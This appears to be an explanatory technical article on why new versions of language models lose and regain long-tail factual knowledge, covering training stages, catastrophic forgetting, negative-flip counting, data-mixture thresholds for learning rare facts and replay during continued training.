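# Why New Versions of AI Models Lose and Regain Niche Factual Knowledge

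## What changes between two versions of a model, and what losing a fact can mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release new versions of their models every few months, and a new version usually scores higher than its predecessor on most public tests. But it can miss questions that its predecessor answered correctly, including questions about obscure facts, such as the year a minor politician died or who designed a provincial railway station. Sometimes a later version gets the same questions right again. Why this happens depends on what the developer changed between versions, which developers rarely publish in full.

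### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, that those operations use. Training sets the weights. A training program takes a passage of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the network assign a probability to every possible next token at each position. The error on a passage of $T$ tokens is

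$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is large wherever the network gave the actual next token a low probability. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made $L$ smaller, then repeats this with more text, trillions of tokens of it.

A model picks up facts by learning to predict the next word, without anyone entering them one by one. In a sentence that begins "Oasis played their first gig at the", grammar narrows the next word to a noun or a name, but only the fact singles out the Boardwalk club. After training on enough sentences like this, the model's weights favour the right name, and the model can state it without a search engine or a document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, because the weights are the network's parameters.

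A long-tail fact is one that appears in few training documents. Training therefore adjusts the weights towards it only a few times, and because the same weights also store other facts, training on unrelated text can partly undo those adjustments. The few documents also vary little in wording, so the model may recall the fact only when a question resembles the original sentence. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in tests of 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. For the strongest models, the share of facts stored in the weights differed by only a few percentage points between popular and long-tail facts, but the gap in correct answers to ordinary questions often exceeded 25 points. So for facts like those in Wikipedia, a weak hold mostly means that the model has trouble recalling the fact. Facts that never reached an encyclopedia may well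 be both stored and recalled less often.

### The stages of training

The clearest public account of how a developer builds a modern model comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the data and intermediate states of its models along with the finished product. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a model with 32 billion weights that went through these stages:

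- Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text, with a large collection of scientific papers.
- Mid-training on 100 billion tokens that the team selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general-knowledge question answering. Another 100 billion tokens followed, to accustom the model to long documents.
- Supervised fine-tuning, which still uses next-token prediction, but on example requests with good answers.
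- Preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.
- Reinforcement learning, largely on checkable tasks. The model produces its own attempts at, for instance, a mathematics problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

After the training stage on long documents, the network is a base model, which continues text competently but does not reliably answer questions. The last three stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Training the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

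A model must learn most of its obscure facts in pretraining, because that is where it sees the documents that contain them. Later training stages adjust the same weights, but their training examples rarely involve those facts. A reward for solving an equation, for example, doesn't depend on whether the model can still name a provincial architect, so any effect of reinforcement learning on its recall of that name is a side effect.

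### What "a new version" can be

The smallest change is more post-training on the same base model. To make Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, the team ran the reinforcement learning on its existing 32-billion-weight model for longer.

A developer can also update the base model by training it further on newer or different text, then repeating the post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built the base of V3.1 by training the original V3 base on another 839 billion tokens, in two phases that extended the length of text it could handle.

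A developer can also start again with fresh weights and a new data mixture (the shares of web text, code, encyclopedias and so on), so everything can change at once. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, for example, have separate base models. From the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 assistant to its Olmo 3 counterpart, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, rose from 77.1 to 86.4. The score on PopQA, which asks short questions about people, places and works ranging from famous to obscure, fell from 37.2 to 30.9. Unlike the older assistant, the newer one writes out its reasoning before it answers, so we cannot tell from these two scores whether the base model or the post-training caused the drop.

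The last possibility is that the new version is a smaller model, which developers often train to imitate a larger one (distillation). Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared model sizes within the Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 families and found that the smaller models rarely produced a correct answer that the larger ones missed, so their knowledge was roughly a subset of the larger models' knowledge. Users can therefore lose facts when a service moves them from a large model to a newer small one, even if the developer did nothing wrong.

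Version names do not reveal which of these happened. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the form includes a line on whether the model derives from an earlier one. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash as all based on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification or fine-tune of any prior model, even though its version number is only 0.1 higher than GPT-5.1's.

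These declarations are ambiguous, because "based on" could cover extra post-training, a refreshed base or distillation. Press accounts also sometimes conflict with them. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.5 as the first base the company had trained afresh since GPT-4.5. That would put GPT-5.2, whose patchy recall of when obscure people died started an argument about its origins, on an older base. OpenAI's own filing probably deserves more weight, since the company knows the answer and has a legal duty to give it. But outsiders cannot learn from such a filing how far the new training text differed from the old. For some other models, even a filing is hard to find. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from a research lab in Dublin, lists Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models whose summaries the lab could not find.

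### Four ways to lose a fact

The oldest explanation for a lost fact is that new training destroyed it. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had them all right, and then on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of the new sums, correct answers to the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the figure was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero. This sharp loss of earlier learning through training on something new is called catastrophic forgetting, and French attributes it to the single set of shared weights that also allows networks to generalise. Early work by Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often needed very little time to relearn what it had apparently lost,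 so some of the old learning must have survived. Later work found other cases in which less of it did.

That complication remains, and modern practice has added others. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first keeper of the lighthouse at Hallin Point was Joseph Marrack. Four web pages mention this, all copied from one local-history site. The first version of a model answers correctly when asked who the first keeper was, and four more versions follow.

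For version 2, the developer keeps the same base model and adds post-training that rewards it for answering "I don't know" on the kinds of questions it often gets wrong. Asked about Hallin Point, version 2 answers "I don't know", but when pressed for its best guess, it answers "Joseph Marrack". The model still has the fact but withholds it, which is usually called abstention. Abstention can be a sensible policy. For example, Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 Nano, a very small model, declines most questions on thinly covered topics, where its answers would nearly all be wrong.

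For version 3, the developer relaxes the abstention training and adds a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The model now answers a direct question with "Thomas Pascoe", a plausible but wrong name for the lighthouse keeper. It still has the correct name stored, because when someone pastes in the opening of the local-history page and stops just before the name, the model continues with "Joseph Marrack".

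Calderon and colleagues tested this distinction. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original text that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed at the end of that text. The model gets eight attempts at each task, and more than half of the gradable ones must be right on at least one of the two. They count the fact as known only if the model meets the same threshold on all four plain questions, which vary the wording and the direction ("where did Oasis first play?" and "who first played at the Boardwalk?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. A model may also recognise a fact it cannot produce. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time.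 When they proposed a score instead, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

For version 4 the developer refreshes the base with several hundred billion tokens of recent text, including thousands of pages about other lighthouses. Now the opening of the local-history page brings out a wrong name too, and Marrack does no better than chance in a list of candidates. The new training has overwritten the fact, or at least no test from outside can find it. (Quick relearning, of the kind Hetherington and Seidenberg saw, would reopen the question.)

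Version 5 has a completely new base. Its developer filtered the web text more strictly, which removed the local-history site and its copies, so the new base never learned the fact. Version 5 has different weights from version 4, and the knowledge in the weights of version 4 and every other model is unchanged.

Someone who asks each version the plain question gets one "I don't know" and then three wrong names, and has no way to tell the three apart.

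Suppose a sixth version answers "Joseph Marrack". If it descends from version 2, the developer may only have loosened the rule on abstaining, without the model learning anything. If it descends from version 3, better post-training, or more reasoning before the answer, may have made it able to recall a fact that was still in its weights. If it descends from version 4, the developer had to put the fact back, for example through replay, which means mixing some of the earlier training data into the later training. The developer might also have restarted training from a copy of the weights saved before the damage. If it descends from version 5, the model has to learn the fact from its training text for the first time, so the product line has regained the fact but no individual network has.

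Knowing whether two versions share a base model narrows the possible explanations for a lost fact. If they share an unchanged base and the older version could state the fact, then the base had learned it. Either post-training overwrote the fact, the newer version lost access to it, or the newer version abstains from answering. If the newer version has a new base, the loss can't come from overwriting the older version's copy. The new base may have learned the fact early in its own pretraining and lost it before the end, but its answers would look the same as if it had never learned it.

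### Counting the losses

An overall score cannot show any of this, because it nets losses against gains. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the old version gets 600 right and the new one gets 620. A question-by-question comparison may show that the new version lost 80 of the old correct answers and gained 100 others. Each of the 80 questions that went from right to wrong is called a negative flip. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that such losses matter separately because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

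The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, here 80/600, or about 13%. Published figures often use a different denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which studied the problem in image classifiers, divides by all questions, as do Harmon and colleagues. That would give 80/1,000, or 8%. Dividing by the old version's correct answers fits the question of lost knowledge better, because a model can only lose knowledge it had.

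Some flips occur even when the model's design and training data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were losses, the second classifier would get 5.2% of all images wrong that the first got right, or nearly 7% of the first's correct answers. A new base model should cause some flips of this kind whatever its training data. Among language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update brought a smaller overall gain.

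Lucky guesses inflate the count further on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, and that its guesses before and after an update are independent. If $a$ is the old accuracy and $b$ the new, the share of all questions that should flip from right to wrong by luck alone is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b).$$

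With four options and the scores above, this is $(0.4/3)\times 0.38$, or about 0.051. About 51 of the 80 flips would then be noise, and about 29 would reflect a real loss of knowledge. Guessing has much less effect on questions that require the model to write out a name or a date, so they are better for testing obscure facts.

A test that marks "I don't know" as wrong will count both version 2 and version 5 of the lighthouse model as negative flips, even though version 2 could have given the keeper's name.

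## Theory and pretraining experiments: how the data mixture decides which rare facts are learned

In the lighthouse example, version 5 never learned the keeper's name because its developer had filtered out the pages that contained it. But a base model can also fail to learn a fact that appears in its training text, even thousands of times. Whether it learns the fact depends on the model's size, how often the fact appears, and what else in the data mixture competes for the same weights.

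### How much a model can store

Measuring how many facts a model can store requires knowing exactly which facts its training text contains, and nobody knows this for web text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) therefore uses invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, then put these details into template sentences. A model cannot work out random details, so it has to store them. Their information content is also easy to calculate. For example, picking one of 200 birth cities takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits.

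Models of many sizes, trained only on such biographies, all stored about 2 bits per weight after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. With 100 exposures per fact, the models stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight, so a model could in principle lose facts just because a company compressed it to run it more cheaply.

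These figures, which suggest that large models have plenty of room for obscure facts, come from models trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text junk and showed each useful fact 100 times, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. The junk reduced stored knowledge by a factor of 3 when each fact appeared 300 times, and by a factor of 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times. At 100 exposures, adding a special token to the start of every useful passage, much as a web address marks its source, lowered the factor from 20 to 2.

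Earlier evidence comes from real text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, they deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-weight model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but had little room to fall on those with few, which the original model already answered poorly.

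Kandpal and colleagues also found that quiz facts that are common in one large text collection are usually common in others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across five collections. Replacing one broad web collection with another should therefore not affect a model's knowledge of most facts of this kind. But most of these quiz facts appear between 100 and 100,000 times, whereas a fact with only four source pages could easily be in one collection and missing from the next.

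### Biographies mixed into web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures of real web text and invented biographies, with the biographies making up a fixed share of the tokens. The models used the openly published Pythia design and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each biography gave five facts, with the order and wording chosen anew each time it appeared. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and it had to continue with exactly the right value. Guessing would get 0.44% right.

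The model with 70 million weights (70M for short) trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 people in the biographies. Averaged over three runs, it did as follows:

| Biographies' share of the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

At shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the 410M model, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, did no better than guessing, but at 0.4 it reached about 80%. Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed share, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then climbed quickly past 60%. Smaller shares required larger models to reach this threshold. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights also showed a threshold, though their runs were much shorter and used only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies, respectively.

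The 410M model had enough capacity to store every person's details. The five details of one person take about 46 bits, so 1.28 million people need about 59 million bits. Even at Allen-Zhu and Li's lower rate of 1 bit per weight, the model could store about seven times that.

Longer training also didn't help much. Gu and colleagues trained the 70M model for 16 times as long at a share of 0.2, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. The 410M model did no better at the same share after training for four times as long and seeing each biography about 200 times. At high shares, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy. Below about 0.4, the training needed rose much faster. At 0.25, it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicts.

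This is hard to reconcile with Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment, in which extra exposures nearly eliminated the problem. The filler may explain the difference. Web text contains useful patterns at every level of rarity, so it can keep competing for capacity however long training lasts.

### Why there is a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem, the puzzle of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable contents. In their analysis, a model with a capacity of $M$ bits, trained as well as possible, stores $m$ bits of biography facts and uses the other $M-m$ bits for patterns in web text. Biographies make up a share $r$ of the training text, and storing all of them takes $H$ bits.

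Every biography fact is equally common. Let $p$ be the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Then each stored bit lowers the error on biographies by the same amount, $p$, until all $H$ bits are in:

$$L_{\text{facts}}(m) = p\,(H-m).$$

Web text is different. The first bits of capacity go to common words and grammar, which lower the error a great deal, and later bits go to rarer and rarer patterns. In practice the error on web text falls as a power of the capacity $n$ available for it:

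$$L_{\text{web}}(n) = C + A\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. One more bit lowers this error by $A\alpha\,n^{-\alpha-1}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The total error that training tries to reduce is

$$L(m) = r\,p\,(H-m) + (1-r)\left[C + A\,(M-m)^{-\alpha}\right].$$

If all the capacity is on web text ($m=0$), moving one bit to the biographies lowers the loss by $rp$ and raises it by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. If the increase is larger, the move makes the model worse. Moving a second bit would raise the loss on web text even more, because each bit matters more there when less capacity is left. In that case, the best possible model stores no biographies at all, even if all of them together would take up only a small part of its capacity.

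The balance tips when the saving equals the cost, that is, when

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{A\,\alpha}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

Above this point, moving bits of capacity from web text to the biographies lowers the overall loss until either all the biographies are stored or web text has too little capacity left. If $H$ is small compared with $M$, each bit moved raises the loss on web text by nearly the same amount, so a small further rise in $r$ takes the model from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them.

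For small shares, $1-r$ is close to 1, so the critical share is proportional to $1/(p\,M^{\alpha+1})$. The frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture is $rp$, and its critical value is therefore

$$f_{\text{crit}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

This is a power law in model size. The exponent is greater than 1 because a larger model has more capacity and also gains less from learning the next web pattern, since it has already learned more of the web text.

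To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and found, for each model size, the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This gave an exponent of 1.152, compared with a prediction of 1.283 based on how error on web text fell with model size ($\alpha \approx 0.283$). With these exponents, a fact must appear 2.2 to 2.4 times as often for a model half the size to learn it, and 14 to 19 times as often for a model a tenth of the size.

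The formula predicts the threshold's location better than its sharpness. At 2 bits per weight, the 70M model should go from learning no biographies to learning all of them when the ratio of biographies to web text rises by about 15%. In the table above, that ratio grows by a factor of about 2.5 as the biography share rises from 0.25 to 0.45, yet accuracy reaches only 58%. Real training is less efficient than the ideal learner assumed in the derivation.

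### A check with numbers

The formula also predicts how the threshold moves with the number of facts, which can be checked against results for the 410M model. Gu and colleagues kept the biography share at 0.2 and trained the model on random subsets of the 1.28 million people, but scored it on all of them. When trained on 720,000 people, it got 39.8% right, or about 70% for the people it had seen. When trained on 800,000, it got 1.2% right. So at a biography-to-web ratio of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, the threshold lies between 720,000 and 800,000 people.

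The more people share the same amount of text, the less often each one appears, so $p$ is inversely proportional to the number of people and the critical ratio is directly proportional to it. For the full 1.28 million, the critical ratio should lie between

$$0.25 \times \frac{1{,}280{,}000}{800{,}000} = 0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25 \times \frac{1{,}280{,}000}{720{,}000} \approx 0.44.$$

A ratio $x$ corresponds to a share of $x/(1+x)$, so the critical share is between 0.29 and 0.31. In the experiment, the model learned none of the biographies at a share of 0.3 and most of them at 0.4, which is consistent with a threshold at the upper end of that range or slightly above it. For a model half the size, the critical ratio would be 2.2 to 2.4 times as high, so biographies would have to make up about half of the training text.

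### What this means for new versions

Suppose a developer trains a new base model of the same size and cuts one source from 40% of the text to 30%. If the source behaves like these biographies, the new model learns almost nothing from it, even though three-quarters of the source's text is still there. Scores on general tests may even rise. The 410M model averaged 57.4% on five general tests when its training text contained no biographies and 55.3% when biographies made up 30% of it.

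Adding more facts to a niche can also cause a model to lose knowledge of it if the niche's share of the training data stays fixed, because each fact then appears less often. Increasing the number of biographies by 11%, from 720,000 to 800,000, at a fixed share pushed each one below the threshold, and the model learned almost none of them. A smaller successor can also fall below the threshold, even when trained on the same mixture.

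A later base model can learn the whole niche again if it is larger or if its data mixture gives the source slightly more weight.

Because of the threshold, finding a lost fact in the new model's training text does not show that the base model ever learned it. The experiments that started from fresh weights also provide little evidence about what happens when a developer updates an existing base model. In that case, the old facts are already in the weights, and what happens to them depends on further training and on replay.

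A model below the threshold for a fact usually still gives an answer. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can often reduce its training error on a rare fact by predicting a common, generic continuation instead of the true name. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked language models for academic references, and one model with 8 billion weights came up with an author called Smith in all 24 topics.

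### Do real facts have a threshold?

No niche makes up 30% of a real training mixture. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2. But what matters is how often each fact appears, and the frequency needed to learn it falls quickly as models grow. When biographies make up 30% or 40% of the mixture, each of the 1.28 million appears roughly 2,300 or 3,100 times per trillion tokens. Based on the two exponents, the threshold for a 32-billion-weight model like Olmo 3 would be around 10 to 20 appearances per trillion tokens, or 50 to 110 over its 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates the law across a 78-fold difference in size. Still, a lighthouse keeper with four web pages would be well below the threshold.

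A more serious difference is that real facts are not equally common. In the experiment, all facts have the same frequency, so they cross the threshold together. Suppose the $k$-th most common fact in a source appears with frequency proportional to $k^{-1.23}$, the rate that Smith and colleagues measured for scholarly concepts. The model then learns facts down to some rank proportional to $r^{1/1.23}$, where $r$ is the source's share of the mixture. Cutting that share by a quarter multiplies the rank by $0.75^{1/1.23} \approx 0.79$, so the model would lose the rarest facts, about a fifth of those it had known, and keep the rest.

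Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, build a general theory on this idea. They assume that sources such as code and books share their most common skills but differ in the rare ones. Like Gu and colleagues, they also assume that the rare skills compete for the model's limited capacity. Because skills vary in frequency within every source, the predicted error on each source as a whole changes smoothly with the mixture, without the sudden jump in Gu and colleagues' work. The theory fitted measured errors better than earlier formulas.

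Tests on real facts mostly show smooth curves too. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas, and checked the answers against scholarly databases. The quality of the references rose gradually with model size and with the number of publications on the topic. Among the Llama models, the share of references that were entirely correct was 30% at 8 billion weights, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Many of the others were real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year or the journal. The study is correlational, and the models could give any references on a topic, so their answers could be limited to the ones they had learned best.

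Larger models know more obscure facts, and newer training methods have not made up for a smaller size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not score significantly better than older ones of the same size. Small models have improved greatly at reasoning over the same period, so a smaller successor can match or beat its predecessor on most tests and still know fewer obscure facts.

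Individual facts could still have sharp thresholds even though both sets of curves are smooth, because an average over many facts of different rarity would look smooth anyway. Li similarly points out that accuracy within each tier follows an S-shaped curve, and that seven such curves at different positions average to nearly a straight line.

Gu and colleagues' test on real facts doesn't settle this either. They took questions from PopQA and used the monthly page views of the matching Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in web text. For models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, they found the popularity above which a model got 60% of the questions right. This threshold generally fell with model size, following a power law, as the theory predicts. But a gradual curve would also cross 60% somewhere, so the test supports the power law without showing that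 there is a jump. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less visible in mixed real data and claim them only for individual pieces of knowledge.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support for competition between rare and common material in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserted made-up tasks, such as comparing arbitrary symbols according to a hidden order, at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Models also learned the task less well when the same number of examples came in bunches with longer gaps between them.

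In a simpler version of the experiment, small networks learned a little of the rare task from each burst of examples, then lost it while training on common tasks. Larger networks kept enough to build on at the next burst. This suggests a plausible mechanism for the knapsack argument, in which updates from common tasks undo those from the rare task and training needs no separate step to select what to store. The study used tasks with a general rule, though, and isolated facts may behave differently.

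For very large models, the number of exposures may matter more than capacity. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) describes learning as fast at first, then flat, then fast again once the model has seen enough examples of rare knowledge. If this is right, more training on the same mixture would eventually help. It did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment but not in Gu and colleagues', and we don't yet know which result better describes a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

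Based on all this, I think each fact has its own threshold for being learned, so knowledge from a broad source fades gradually.

A model could still lose its knowledge of a narrow field almost all at once, because the facts in that field may all be about equally rare. For example, entries in a local register of lighthouses, each with one page on the same site, are more like the invented biographies than Wikipedia as a whole is.

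### Two ways to get rare facts over the threshold

If a model learns a fact only when it appears often enough in the training data, a developer can make the fact appear more often without giving its source a larger share of that data. Gu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

One method is to discard some of the facts. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 410M model learned almost nothing from all 1.28 million of them, but when trained on a random quarter, it answered about 94% of the questions on those people correctly. The method also worked when an existing 410M model was trained further on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, with paraphrases added. Keeping half of the people increased the number of facts learned fourfold. The drawback is that the model never sees the discarded facts. If two versions were trained on different random halves, each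 would learn facts the other missed, and users would see facts disappear and come back for no visible reason.

The other way is to state the facts more briefly. The team condensed each Wikipedia biography into a short line with the name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the full text while keeping the total share at 0.1. The model learned about four times as many birth dates when the short lines came to 10% of the length of the original biographies, and about 20 times as many at 30%. This method keeps everyone in the training text, but it only helps with the details included in the short lines.

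### Why small trial models can mislead

Training a full-size model on every candidate mixture is too expensive, so developers often compare mixtures on small models first. Gu and colleagues warn that this can be badly misleading for rare facts. In their runs with 320,000 biographies at a share of 0.2, the 70M model scored 0.4%, no better than guessing, while the 410M model learned nearly all of the biographies. A developer who relied on the 70M trial would conclude that the biographies were useless and might drop them, leaving the full-size model without facts it could easily have learned.

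Other work finds that small trials predict well how data mixtures will perform in large models. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that models with 83 million and 1.6 billion weights ranked mixtures of two text collections in almost the same order. Dai and Zheng likewise used results from small models to find mixtures that worked well for larger ones. But these studies judged mixtures by prediction error over broad bodies of text, and any one obscure fact barely affects that error. A small trial can therefore find a mixture that is good by that measure without showing whether a large model will learn the facts of a particular niche.

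*Olmix* (2026), which describes the method used to choose mixtures throughout the development of Olmo 3, cites evidence that prediction error per byte of text in small-scale trials can guide the choice of mixture. That may well be right for general ability. But if only the full-size model is large enough to learn a niche, every small trial will score close to zero on it, whether the mixture is good or bad.

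## Controlled experiments: what further training does to facts already learned

In a controlled experiment, researchers confirm that a model knows certain facts, train it on something else, and ask about the same facts again. Because they choose the later training data, they can trace a loss to its cause, which outsiders can't do when comparing two commercial releases.

### How fast a fact fades

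In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of half-trained versions of OLMo, an early model from the Allen Institute. They added 120 invented passages to the ordinary text, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Depending on the run, a passage appeared once, ten times word for word, or ten times in paraphrase, with 100 updates between appearances. After each update, the team measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of sentences about the passage.

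Each appearance raised that probability at once, and it then sank while the model trained on other text. Let $R(t)$ be the share of the gain (in log probability) that remains $t$ updates after the peak that follows the last appearance. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of $t$:

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

A fact therefore loses as much between updates 1,000 and 2,000 as between updates 100 and 200. The loss slows over time, but the line eventually reaches zero when extrapolated. Chang and colleagues suggest that if the mentions of a fact are more updates apart than it takes to reach zero, the model never learns it, however long training lasts. This would be another reason for the thresholds in pretraining.

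A 7-billion-weight model that had already seen 500 billion tokens forgot exact sentences faster after word-for-word repetition (decay constant $a$ = 0.25) than after paraphrases ($a$ = 0.21). The faster rate applies to a fact that survives only in copies of one web page, like the keeper of Hallin Point, because the model always sees it in the same words.

Batch size and learning rate also affected how quickly facts faded. Training updates the weights once per batch of passages, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves them. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 passages to 128, the estimated zero point came dozens of times sooner, counted in tokens. Repeated facts faded more slowly late in pretraining, but only because the learning rate had fallen by then; the difference disappeared when the same constant rate was used at every stage.

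### Eleven years of web text, one month at a time

A developer who refreshes a base model wants it to learn from recent text without forgetting what it learned from older text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated such updates on a large scale. They trained models with 3 billion weights on the May 2013 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then on each of the next 113 releases in turn, up to July 2024. For comparison, they also trained models from scratch with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the releases up to its cutoff.

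The table shows the error per token, averaged over all updates, minus the error of a model trained from scratch on all 114 releases, so lower is better.

| Method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, with a peak learning rate that falls over the years | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, with the falling peak rate | −0.002 | 0.016 |
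| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Training on new text alone did best on the current month and worst on older ones. Replay removed nearly all of the loss, and with the falling peak rate it matched periodic retraining on older months with 2.6 times less computation. The comparison slightly favors the updated models, because they had seen 440 billion tokens by the end, while the comparison model had seen 220 billion. When Li and colleagues gave the updated models only 220 billion tokens, the same recipe left an extra error of 0.025 on older months.

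The best peak learning rate for the monthly updates was a thirtieth of the one used for the first release. Higher rates made every result worse. With lower rates, the model again retained more of the old text but learned less of the new.

Replay improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum and of the manual for NumPy, an old programming library, but worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and for PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Much of the useful text about NumPy is in the early data releases. Without replay, the models got better at predicting the NumPy manual until about 2016 and then worse until 2024. For PyTorch, replay used training time on pages that predate the library.

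Models retained facts in Wikipedia fairly well even without replay. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring the error on proper nouns in passages that had not changed between editions. Models trained only on new text had an extra error of 0.026 on older editions, compared with 0.017 with half replay and 0.013 with periodic retraining. Models often made their best predictions for a given month years after training on that month's web pages. A likely reason is that later releases contain Wikipedia again, which has the same effect as replay. Later releases would not repeat the pages of a local-history site that had gone offline.

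These are averages of prediction error. Li and colleagues also tried to count correct answers, but the counts were too noisy to use at this scale.

### How little replay can be enough

Half of the training text is an expensive amount of replay. For shorter training on a narrow subject, far less seems to do. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and then trained them on one of twelve kinds of text, such as emails, court opinions or mathematics problems. They mixed in between 0% and 5% of pretraining text. Across 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the error on pretraining text afterwards to within about half a per cent:

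$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $D$ is the amount of new text, $N$ the number of weights and $p$ the replayed share. The other letters are constants that differ by kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with model size. With the fitted values of $\alpha$, making a model ten times as large reduces forgetting by a factor of 2 to 6.5.

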